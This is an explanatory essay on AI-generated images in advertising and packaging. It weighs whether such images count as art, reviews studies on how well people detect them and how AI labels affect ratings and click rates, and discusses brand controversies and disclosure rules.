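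Marcel Duchamp's work provides a better objection. He exhibited factory-made objects such as a urinal, and museums treat them as landmarks of modern art even though he made very few choices. Art therefore can't be defined by the number of choices the artist makes. In a conversation published by TU Dresden, Chiang later described art as concentrated intention, and generative AI as a way of diluting it by turning small inputs into large outputs. This description fits Duchamp's work better, because a single deliberate act can involve a great deal of intention. But it also fits the work of a designer who has one very good idea and prompts for it once. The number of choices better explains why quickly prompted pictures so often look generic.

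### The maker's achievement

Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics had ignored, forged a Vermeer in the 1930s to embarrass them. A leading expert called it Vermeer's masterpiece. After the war, Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling another of his fakes to Hermann Göring, and he confessed to forgery. The painting looked the same after his confession, so some writers have argued that anyone who stopped admiring it was a snob.

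The philosopher Denis Dutton disagreed, using the example of a piano recording. A listener is thrilled by the speed of the playing until a friend tells him that the engineers sped up the tape. In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton argues that the listener is right to be disappointed, because he was enjoying the sounds and also admiring what he thought a pianist had done. Dutton holds that every work of art is in this sense a performance, and that a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what somebody achieved.

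Some words of praise also depend on someone having made the object. If something that looks carved turns out to be driftwood, it can still be graceful or jagged, but not witty or economical, because nobody made it that way.

Dutton's theory allows for new tools. He writes that airbrushes and synthesisers changed what counts as an achievement, and that if engineers routinely altered recordings, listeners could learn to admire the engineering, provided they knew about it. The photographer Boris Eldagsen took a similar view when he refused his prize and asked for separate competitions.

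Suppose the fox on the lemonade poster looks like a watercolour. A passer-by who admires the brushwork is in the same position as the listener, because nobody painted the fox. If the fox is labelled as AI-generated, the same person can still admire the idea, the selection and the layout, which are the designer's work. Most people who see a poster don't stop to admire brushwork, so the misrepresentation is usually slight. It would be serious if the company advertised "hand-painted labels".

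The history of photography is the standard reply to these doubts. Hertzmann recalls that the painter Paul Delaroche reportedly declared painting dead after seeing an early photograph in 1839, and that Baudelaire warned in 1859 that photography would corrupt art. No American art museum held a photography exhibition until 1910. By then painters had moved away from strict realism, partly because cameras could now produce realistic images, and Hertzmann predicts a similar course for AI.

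That history is less comforting for commercial illustrators. By 1850, photographs of Roman ruins had replaced the etchings that tourists used to buy, and cheap photographic portraits displaced hand-cut silhouettes. The people who lost work made pictures for practical purposes, as illustrators of packaging and advertisements do, while the painters who benefited from photography were mostly making pictures for their own sake.

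### Does it matter for a picture bought to do a job?

Whether an AI-generated image is art usually matters very little in commercial use. The drinks company needs a fox that buyers recognise, that doesn't mislead them about the lemonade, and that it can lawfully use. An advertisement doesn't need artistic merit to qualify for American copyright, as Holmes made clear in *Bleistein*. Even Chiang accepts that some writing only needs to exist, for instance to attract advertising views, and he hardly blames people who automate it. He does worry that automation will increase the demand for such material.

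Whether AI-generated images are art becomes relevant again when customers are paying partly for a person's achievement, as they are with a picture book, a signed print or a bottle with a named artist's label. A brand that sells to painters and designers has a similar problem, since its customers are likely to care how it gets its pictures. In these cases, buyers may raise the question even if the company ignores it.

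### How well can people tell?

In the largest public test, in late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers to judge which of 50 pictures were AI-generated; 26 were. Its author had removed AI images with obvious faults such as garbled text, and the human pictures included well-regarded works from the Renaissance onwards. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants mistook 42% of the AI-generated pictures for human work and 37% of the human pictures for AI.

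A company that commissions an illustration from a painter may still be accused of using AI. A signed record of the painter's process would help it answer the accusation.

In a quiz on AI art, people who called art their job or greatest passion got 67% right, compared with 59% for those who said they knew almost nothing about it. The participants had chosen to take the quiz, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average shopper.

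Photographs are no easier to identify. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from Midjourney pictures, 20 at a time. They averaged 54%, though he had picked difficult cases. Accuracy was higher in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), at 69% for everyday scenes and 60% for special ones. People recognised about 80% of the real images for both kinds of scene, but only 58% of the AI-generated images of everyday scenes and 40% of those of special scenes. Much of their apparent skill therefore came from assuming that pictures are real.

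Practice can improve these scores. In the same study, participants who had seen examples spotted 56% of AI-generated images, up from 42%. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that US government analysts got better at telling real from generated images after a 30-minute lesson in 2024. An expert showed them telltale patterns in 50 AI-generated pictures and compared these pictures with seven real ones. Such lessons probably go out of date as models stop producing those patterns.

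The scores also go out of date. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that accuracy often approaches chance as image quality improves, and that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used newer generators than most studies, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and describes its results as a snapshot of models available in July 2025. Image models have improved since, so someone who carefully selected their outputs in late 2026 could probably make a harder test than any of these.

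### Ratings when nobody knows the source

When the source is hidden, people like AI-generated pictures at least as much as human ones. In the blog's test, 9,152 people named a favourite among the pictures they had judged. AI-generated pictures made up 56% of the favourites and 52% of the other pictures. Six of the ten pictures most often named as favourites were AI-generated, including the winner, *Riverside Cafe*. In an earlier study, *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), people shown pairs of works tended to prefer the one from DALL·E 2 to the one by a human artist.

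These results concern selected pictures. People who make AI art submitted their work for the blog's test, and its author discarded the weak ones. The results therefore apply fairly well to a designer who picks one fox picture out of forty, but they are poor evidence about an online shop that generates thousands of product backgrounds without anyone checking the images.

Chen and colleagues also found that people tend to believe a human made the picture they like best. Participants called their own favourite human-made 77% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. To check that this didn't come from a few credulous people or a few convincing pictures, the researchers fitted a simple model:

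chance of the answer "human" = that person's general tendency + that picture's general appearance + b × (1 if it is the person's favourite, otherwise 0)

The value of b was 22 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and about the same size for AI-generated and human-made ones, so it can't come only from people recognising famous paintings.

Among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated image as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Of that 47%, 80% believed a human had made the picture. The participants with the lowest opinion were also the most accurate overall at telling AI-generated images from human ones.

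The data can't show whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or decide that a person made it because they enjoy it. The first explanation is plausible because participants in the blog's test named their favourite after judging all the pictures. In a poetry experiment that the researchers reanalysed, 230 participants instead rated each poem before saying who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were about 11 percentage points more likely to answer "human". They still rated poems by ChatGPT 3.5 higher, at 5.3 on average, than those by Chaucer, Shakespeare and three other poets, at 4.2.

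A customer who loves the unlabelled fox is therefore likely to assume that an illustrator drew it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lowered their ratings of images after learning that AI had made them.

### The same picture under two labels

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers show people identical pictures and change only what they say about the maker. In the first experiment by Horton and colleagues, 119 people each rated 28 pictures, half labelled as human-made and half as AI-made at random. The size of the effect is usually given as

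d = average drop in rating under the AI label ÷ how much that drop varies between people

Pictures with the AI label were rated lower for how expensive they looked (d = 0.57), for skill (d = 0.48) and for liking (d = 0.25). If the drops follow a bell curve, about seven people in ten thought the pictures looked less expensive with the AI label, and about six in ten liked them less. More than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds of picture apart without the labels.

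Part of this effect came from comparing pictures with different labels. In the second experiment, 415 people each saw only one kind of labelling: no labels, an AI label on every picture, or a warning that the set was mixed. The AI label still lowered ratings of skill and price, but it no longer made a significant difference to ratings of qualities such as colourfulness and complexity. This design is closer to the situation of passers-by, who see one lemonade poster rather than a row of alternatives with different labels.

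In a later experiment with 789 people, a painting labelled as human-made seemed more creative when it followed one labelled as AI-made than when it followed another labelled as human-made. Pictures described as collaborations between a person and AI scored between those labelled as human-made and those labelled as AI-made.

Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, labelled AI-generated paintings as either human-made or AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings of profundity and worth most, and barely affected ratings of liking and beauty.

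Later research has mostly confirmed this pattern. De Rooij (2025) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, and sorted the judgements into three groups.

| What people judged | Studies | Effect of knowing that AI was used |
|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as colour and brightness | 6 | Small drop |
| Feelings and preferences, such as beauty, awe and liking | 27 | Small drop |
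| Meaning, creativity and skill | 26 | Moderate drop |

The bias varied considerably between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that it was stronger among older participants, and stronger online than in laboratories or galleries. For pictures of recognisable things, which most advertising uses, it was weaker in judgements of meaning but stronger in emotional response. De Rooij thinks the bias may fade, as hostility to photography did. The weaker effect among younger participants fits that prediction, but it could also mean that people become more sceptical as they age.

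The meta-analysis covers experiments up to September 2024. A newer study, *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), found a similarly modest effect, with average interest of 4.67 for works labelled as AI-made and 4.90 for the same kind of work labelled as human-made. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) describes a study in which people found work less deep, authentic and attractive, but more original, the more AI had contributed to it.

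### Why a label lowers ratings

People value effort, and they assume that making images with AI takes less of it. The 789 participants who judged paintings for creativity also guessed how long each had taken, and guessed shorter times for those with an AI label. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the effort and story people saw in a painting affected how much the label changed their liking for it. Effort explains the drop in profundity ratings less well, because that drop didn't depend on effort in the same way.

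A lack of authenticity explains that drop better. People who look for meaning in a picture usually assume that somebody meant something by it, which is close to Hertzmann's account of art as communication. *Where does the bias begin?* supports this explanation because it found that cues about a work's meaning reduced the bias in how much people liked it. An agency that has to label its fox image as AI-generated could test whether a sentence about the idea behind the campaign also reduces the bias.

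Some people may also feel that AI threatens what makes humans special. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which people thought the same work less creative when it was labelled as AI-made, and so felt less awe. Chen and colleagues note that the effect was strongest among people who believe that only humans can be creative.

Participants may give a picture a low mark for worth because they think it is badly made, or because they object to how it was made. They may worry about artists' livelihoods, for example, or about developers who train models on pictures without permission. Most rating scales don't separate these two reasons. The difference matters to a company because better pictures might win over people who dislike the quality, but only a licensed model or a human illustrator is likely to satisfy people who object to the method.

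Researchers' wording also affects the results. Many experiments present AI as an artist that works alone, which de Rooij considers unrealistic and likely to provoke fears of replacement. The lemonade poster had a designer, and a credit line that names her may draw a milder reaction than the label "AI-generated". The middling scores for collaborations in the Columbia experiments also suggest this.

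### What laboratory ratings cannot show

Rating a picture has no consequences for the participant, so people who mark one down by a fifth of a point may still buy the product it advertises. Only data on sales and clicks can show whether they do.

The choice of images also makes these results harder to apply to commercial work. Most of these experiments used paintings or images in the style of paintings, and participants answered questions about awe and profundity, which few people expect from a soft-drink label. The larger effects on meaning may therefore be a poor guide to packaging, and the smaller effects on liking are probably a better one. The questions about skill and price are more relevant to a book cover or a luxury brand.

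Experimenters also showed participants the label directly, but many people will never notice one on a bus shelter poster. Some who do will connect it with a news story or an argument about a friend's job, and a rating scale doesn't record those associations. A ten-minute experiment can't show what happens when people see such labels every day.

### Do AI images look alike?

If Chiang's argument about averages is right, they do, and one cause may be how developers tune their models. Many use a scoring program, trained on people's choices between pictures, to estimate which images the public will like. They can then adjust an image generator to score higher. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) ran one such program, HPSv3, on about 10,000 real paintings. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked them tenth out of twelve on a leaderboard of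 image generators. Some well-composed paintings, both abstract and realistic, got negative scores.

A generator tuned in this way would learn to avoid much of what painters do. The researchers used another program to check that the captions matched the paintings, and concluded that the low scores reflected unconventional style, not a failure to recognise the subject. The check shows that the captions were accurate, but not that HPSv3 could recognise what the paintings showed. The experiment also measured scores, not generated images, so it is indirect evidence of how alike the generators' own images are.

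Viewers associate AI with a certain look. When people in the blog's test explained their answers, those who used words such as "too perfect" or "too smooth" judged the picture to be human-made only 28% of the time, and those who used words such as "generic" or "soulless" did so 22% of the time. These comments were rare, and some were wrong. They reflect what people expect of AI images as much as what the images are like.

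Sameness is also easy to miss in a preference test, because each picture can be attractive by itself. The drinks company's fox might score very well with a panel but fail to stand out in the shop if three rival brands had used the same generator with similar prompts and got the same soft evening light and glossy fur. A better test would put the label on a shelf among its competitors. A designer can also move away from a model's house style by starting from her own drawing.

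## Does an AI label change how customers respond?

An AI label often changes how customers respond, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a live test on Google's advertising network, advertisements with an AI label got about a third fewer clicks than unlabelled ones made by people. Without a label, AI-generated pictures attract about as many clicks as human-made ones, and sometimes more. There is very little evidence on whether a label changes what people buy.

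### Clicks on unlabelled advertisements

Taboola places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News. In July 2023 it gave advertisers a free tool that generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) analysed advertisements that ran that summer, when Taboola did not tell viewers which ones used AI.

Advertisers chose when to use the tool, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where one advertiser launched AI-generated and human-made pictures on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. That left 4,633 advertisements in 1,186 groups. Viewers clicked on 0.76% of the AI-generated pictures they saw and 0.65% of the human-made ones, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared pictures within each group. Their best estimate was that AI-generated pictures got about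 4% fewer clicks, though the data would fit anything from 13% fewer to 6% more.

The researchers also paid five people to judge whether each picture looked AI-generated. Pictures they suspected were AI-generated got fewer clicks, even when a person had made them.

| Picture | Looks human-made, or hard to say | Looks AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

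Their full model compares an AI-generated picture with a human-made one that looks equally artificial:

AI advantage = 0.287 − 0.518 × (how much the picture looks like AI, from 0 to 1)

The advantage is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no difference. An AI-generated picture that looks definitely human-made gets about a third more clicks, and one that looks definitely AI-generated gets about a fifth fewer. The advantage is zero at 0.55, just past "not sure".

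This doesn't prove that suspecting an image is AI-generated in itself reduces clicks. A picture may look like AI because it is garish or badly made, and viewers may ignore it for that reason. The researchers controlled for measurable features such as colour and sharpness, but these may not capture flaws such as a mangled hand. Taboola, which sells the tool, commissioned the study, according to AdNews' *Study* (2026). The image model dates from 2022, and when the researchers remade 48 of the pictures with a 2024 model, the new ones looked less artificial.

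### Made from scratch or edited by AI

The Taboola data covered only pictures that the tool had generated entirely. Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose used a laboratory experiment and a live campaign to compare advertisements made by human experts, expert designs edited by AI, and advertisements that AI made from scratch, according to Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

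Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a post by a company that sells AI advertising software, reports on the campaign, which promoted beauty brands on Google's Display Network. Its ten ad versions drew 4,026 clicks from 105,999 views. Viewers clicked on 3.73% of the expert advertisements and 4.44% of those AI made from scratch, a gain of 19%. Advertisements that AI edited did no better than the experts' originals.

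The figures are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from about 5% to 33%, assuming the ten versions shared the views equally. Google's software may also have shown the versions to different kinds of people.

According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, people found AI-edited advertisements less realistic, probably because the model had to fit new material around an existing design. Advertisements the model made from scratch were easier to take in and produced stronger emotions. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* suggests that marketers should use image models mainly to create advertisements rather than to polish existing ones.

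That advice has a legal drawback, since a wholly generated picture generally gets no copyright in the United States. Dataïads also reports about 15% more clicks when AI designed the packaging in the picture as well. The lemonade company could use that result only if it sold its drink in the new bottle. Otherwise the advertisement would mislead buyers.

Other evidence on whole advertisements is mixed. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a live test in which a carefully tuned AI system beat both human designers and an AI model optimised only for beauty. But human work did better in Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026). The university and the research firm Ipsos took human-made advertisements for ten brands, such as Visa and Cheerios, had AI make a new one from each brief, and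 showed all 20 to 3,000 Americans. On Ipsos's measure of likely short-term sales, the human work scored 11 points above the benchmark and the AI work five below.

Suspicion can't explain that gap, because 13% of viewers thought they had seen an AI-made advertisement whether or not they had. The gap may instead come from the briefs, since AI did worst when they called for a story or emotion. The human advertisements were also finished campaigns from before 2021, which some viewers may have remembered. AI did best with simple, product-driven briefs, and a fox on a bottle label is closer to those.

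### When the advertiser admits it

In the beauty campaign, advertisements that disclosed the use of AI had a click-through rate of 2.56%. The widely quoted fall of 31.5% is relative to unlabelled human-made advertisements. An agency that has already chosen an AI-generated picture needs to know how the same picture would perform without the label. If all the labelled advertisements had been made from scratch, the rate without a label would be 4.44%, and the fall would be 42%. Some were edited versions, so the label itself probably reduced the click-through rate by between 31.5% and 42%.

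MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* reports on eight studies, some using data from Meta, in which disclosing the use of AI cut click rates by 2.23 percentage points. People took the label as a sign of low effort and assumed that the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. The drop can't be that large in every campaign, since the average click rate on Taboola, for example, was only 0.71%.

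The research company MediaScience showed video advertisements to 900 Americans, with text labels at three different timings, an icon, or no label. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that none of the labels significantly lowered brand choice, brand recognition, memory of the advertisement, liking or perceived production quality. The labels did make more viewers realise that AI had made the advertisement, according to TV Technology's *Study*. MediaScience has an interest in a reassuring result. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports that the company ran the test with its own AI video platform, though a university institute also took part.

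On TikTok, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. Creators had added nearly all the labels themselves, and those who label their posts may differ from those who don't, so this is weak evidence about whether labels affect engagement.

### Which words to use

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested different label wordings on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels.

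In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people. "Manipulated" also made people less willing to share or like the post, while "AI-generated" had almost no effect on either. Participants said "AI-generated" helped them understand how the picture was made more than "manipulated" or "altered" did.

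"Manipulated" is a poor choice for an honest advertiser because it tells viewers less about the method and suggests an intention to deceive. However, the posts in these experiments were misleading, and the researchers ran the experiments in late 2023, when fewer people knew what image generators could do.

The label "AI-generated" can also overstate AI's role. In experiments with news headlines, readers who saw the label assumed AI had written the whole story. A shop that puts a generated beach behind a real bottle could also lose credit for the photograph. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the EU's optional "AI GENERATED" icon is for content that AI made entirely, with no human control beyond prompting, while its optional "AI MODIFIED" icon is for existing content that AI has partly changed. The lemonade poster, with its generated fox and hand-painted border,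 fits neither description well, so the plain "AI" icon with a few words of explanation would be more accurate.

More exact wording may not recover the lost clicks, because both "AI-edited" and "AI-generated" labels hurt the beauty campaign. Vague labels don't seem to help either. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, ran two experiments with 760 people and found that ambiguous labels put a barrier between users and the content. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, compared ten label designs. All ten convinced viewers that AI was involved, but viewers trusted some designs more than others.

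Explaining why an image was AI-generated may soften the reaction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of AI-generated news pictures in which readers responded better when the publisher said it wanted to protect people's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Readers still trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph. Most advertisers would probably have to say they wanted to save money.

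### What happens to the pictures without a label

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some of the posts had AI labels, people thought the unlabelled ones were more authentic. The labels also lowered people's belief in posts whose claims were true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a similar pattern among 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged whether news posts were true, and some saw labels on the AI-generated pictures. The labels helped slightly with false posts that had AI-generated pictures, which people recognised as false 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people who saw labels believed more of the false posts with real photographs and fewer of the true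 posts with generated pictures, and overall they became slightly worse at telling true from false. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement of the post's claim rather than a description of its picture.

The participants in these experiments were not shopping, but the lesson for an online shop is fairly clear. If it labels the generated pictures in half of its listings, customers may take the unlabelled pictures for photographs, including any generated ones that staff missed.

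### Three brands and their critics

In 2024 Coca-Cola used AI to remake its 1995 Christmas commercial with the red lorries, and many people online called it soulless. The advertising research firm System1, which asks viewers what they feel and uses the answers to predict a brand's growth, gave the remake its top score. The score is better evidence about ordinary viewers than the online comments, but it is still a prediction of growth. Viewers may have been responding to the lorries and the music, which had been popular for nearly thirty years.

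In the summer of 2025, readers of American *Vogue* noticed that the blonde model in a Guess advertisement was AI-generated, which the page disclosed in small print. Some readers said they would cancel their subscriptions, but comments and press coverage don't show how many did, or whether Guess sold fewer clothes.

That December, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas film within days of releasing it. The film presented Christmas as the most terrible time of the year, and critics disliked both the gloomy message and the odd-looking people in it. The withdrawal shows that the company wanted the criticism to stop, but not that sales fell or that a cheerful AI-made film would have met the same reaction.

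People choose whether to comment on an advertisement, and many who do may never have been customers. Social networks also tend to spread angry posts widely. No comparable group saw a human-made version, so nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effect of the idea, the season or the brand. Press coverage may also affect reactions by telling people that AI made a picture when they would not have noticed. In the Ipsos test, 40% of viewers couldn't say whether AI was used.

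### What people ask for and what they do

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. They may well click less on a labelled advertisement, since people who want to know something usually mean to act on it. The surveys do not suggest that being honest about AI will earn a brand more trust. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether they did so by choice or because a rule required it.

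Rating experiments and live campaigns seem to disagree about how much this matters. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combined 440 results from 76,142 people, found an average drop of 0.21 standard deviations in how consumers respond to AI of all kinds. That sounds trivial beside a 31.5% fall in clicks. But few people click on any advertisement, and a small loss of interest across the whole audience removes many of those who were only just interested enough. Suppose that interest follows a bell curve and that people click when it passes a fixed point:

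click rate = share of the curve above that point

A fall from 3.73% to 2.56% then requires a shift of only 0.17 standard deviations, and a fall from 4.44% to 2.56% requires 0.25. The average shift in the rating experiments lies between the two, so the results may not conflict.

The same arithmetic makes the MediaScience result less reassuring. Its 900 participants were split into five groups of about 180, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a drop of the typical size.

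Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in what the studies tested. The Taboola study compared AI images with the pictures ordinary advertisers happened to have, while Ipsos compared AI with polished campaigns by large brands. People in a laboratory are also far more likely to notice the advertisement and its label.

An AI label can also increase enquiries while reducing purchases. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling site, some of whom saw a summary of a car's good and bad reviews. The summary led to 2,164 consultation requests and 38 purchases when it was labelled "AI-generated", compared with 1,752 requests and 70 purchases without the label. The researchers think the label made the summary more believable, including the part about the car's faults. This was text about an expensive product,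 so it is only indirect evidence about a picture of lemonade, but it shows that counting only enquiries can mislead an advertiser.

An advertiser can test its own label where the law doesn't require one. At Taboola's average click rate, the advertiser would need about 21,000 views of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 30% fall in clicks. Purchases are rarer, so a test of sales would usually need many more views.

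### Do labels penalise honest advertisers?

The IAB, the trade association behind the American disclosure framework, uses the 31.5% figure to argue for fewer labels. MediaPost's *IAB AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs by a Third* quotes its claim that labelling AI use that deceives nobody "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers". The argument is strongest where some advertisers disclose and others don't. Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements* explains that in places such as the EU, India and New York, Google now puts a visible notice on advertisements that advertisers declare as AI-made. A rival that doesn't declare its AI use avoids the notice, and its picture may look more authentic beside the labelled one.

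But some of the people who didn't click may have been responding sensibly to the label. The live test advertised beauty products, and a buyer has good reason to care whether the skin in the picture belongs to a person. If some people held back for that reason, some of the unlabelled advertisement's clicks were undeserved. The available figures can't separate these people from others who simply dislike AI.

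AI-generated pictures that looked artificial got fewer clicks on Taboola even without a label, so an advertiser whose picture is obviously generated may lose less by labelling it than the 31.5% figure suggests. The disadvantage against rivals who don't disclose comes as much from weak enforcement as from the label, and it would shrink if everyone required to disclose did so.

The IAB's argument works best for pictures like the real bottle on a generated beach, where the buyer learns nothing useful about the drink from an AI label. Adams makes a similar point for the Advertising Research Foundation in *AI Transparency Won’t Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*, arguing that a label helps when it settles a doubt AI created, such as whether the person shown is real. The IAB's argument works badly for a generated model wearing a real coat, because shoppers use the picture to judge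 how the coat will look on them.
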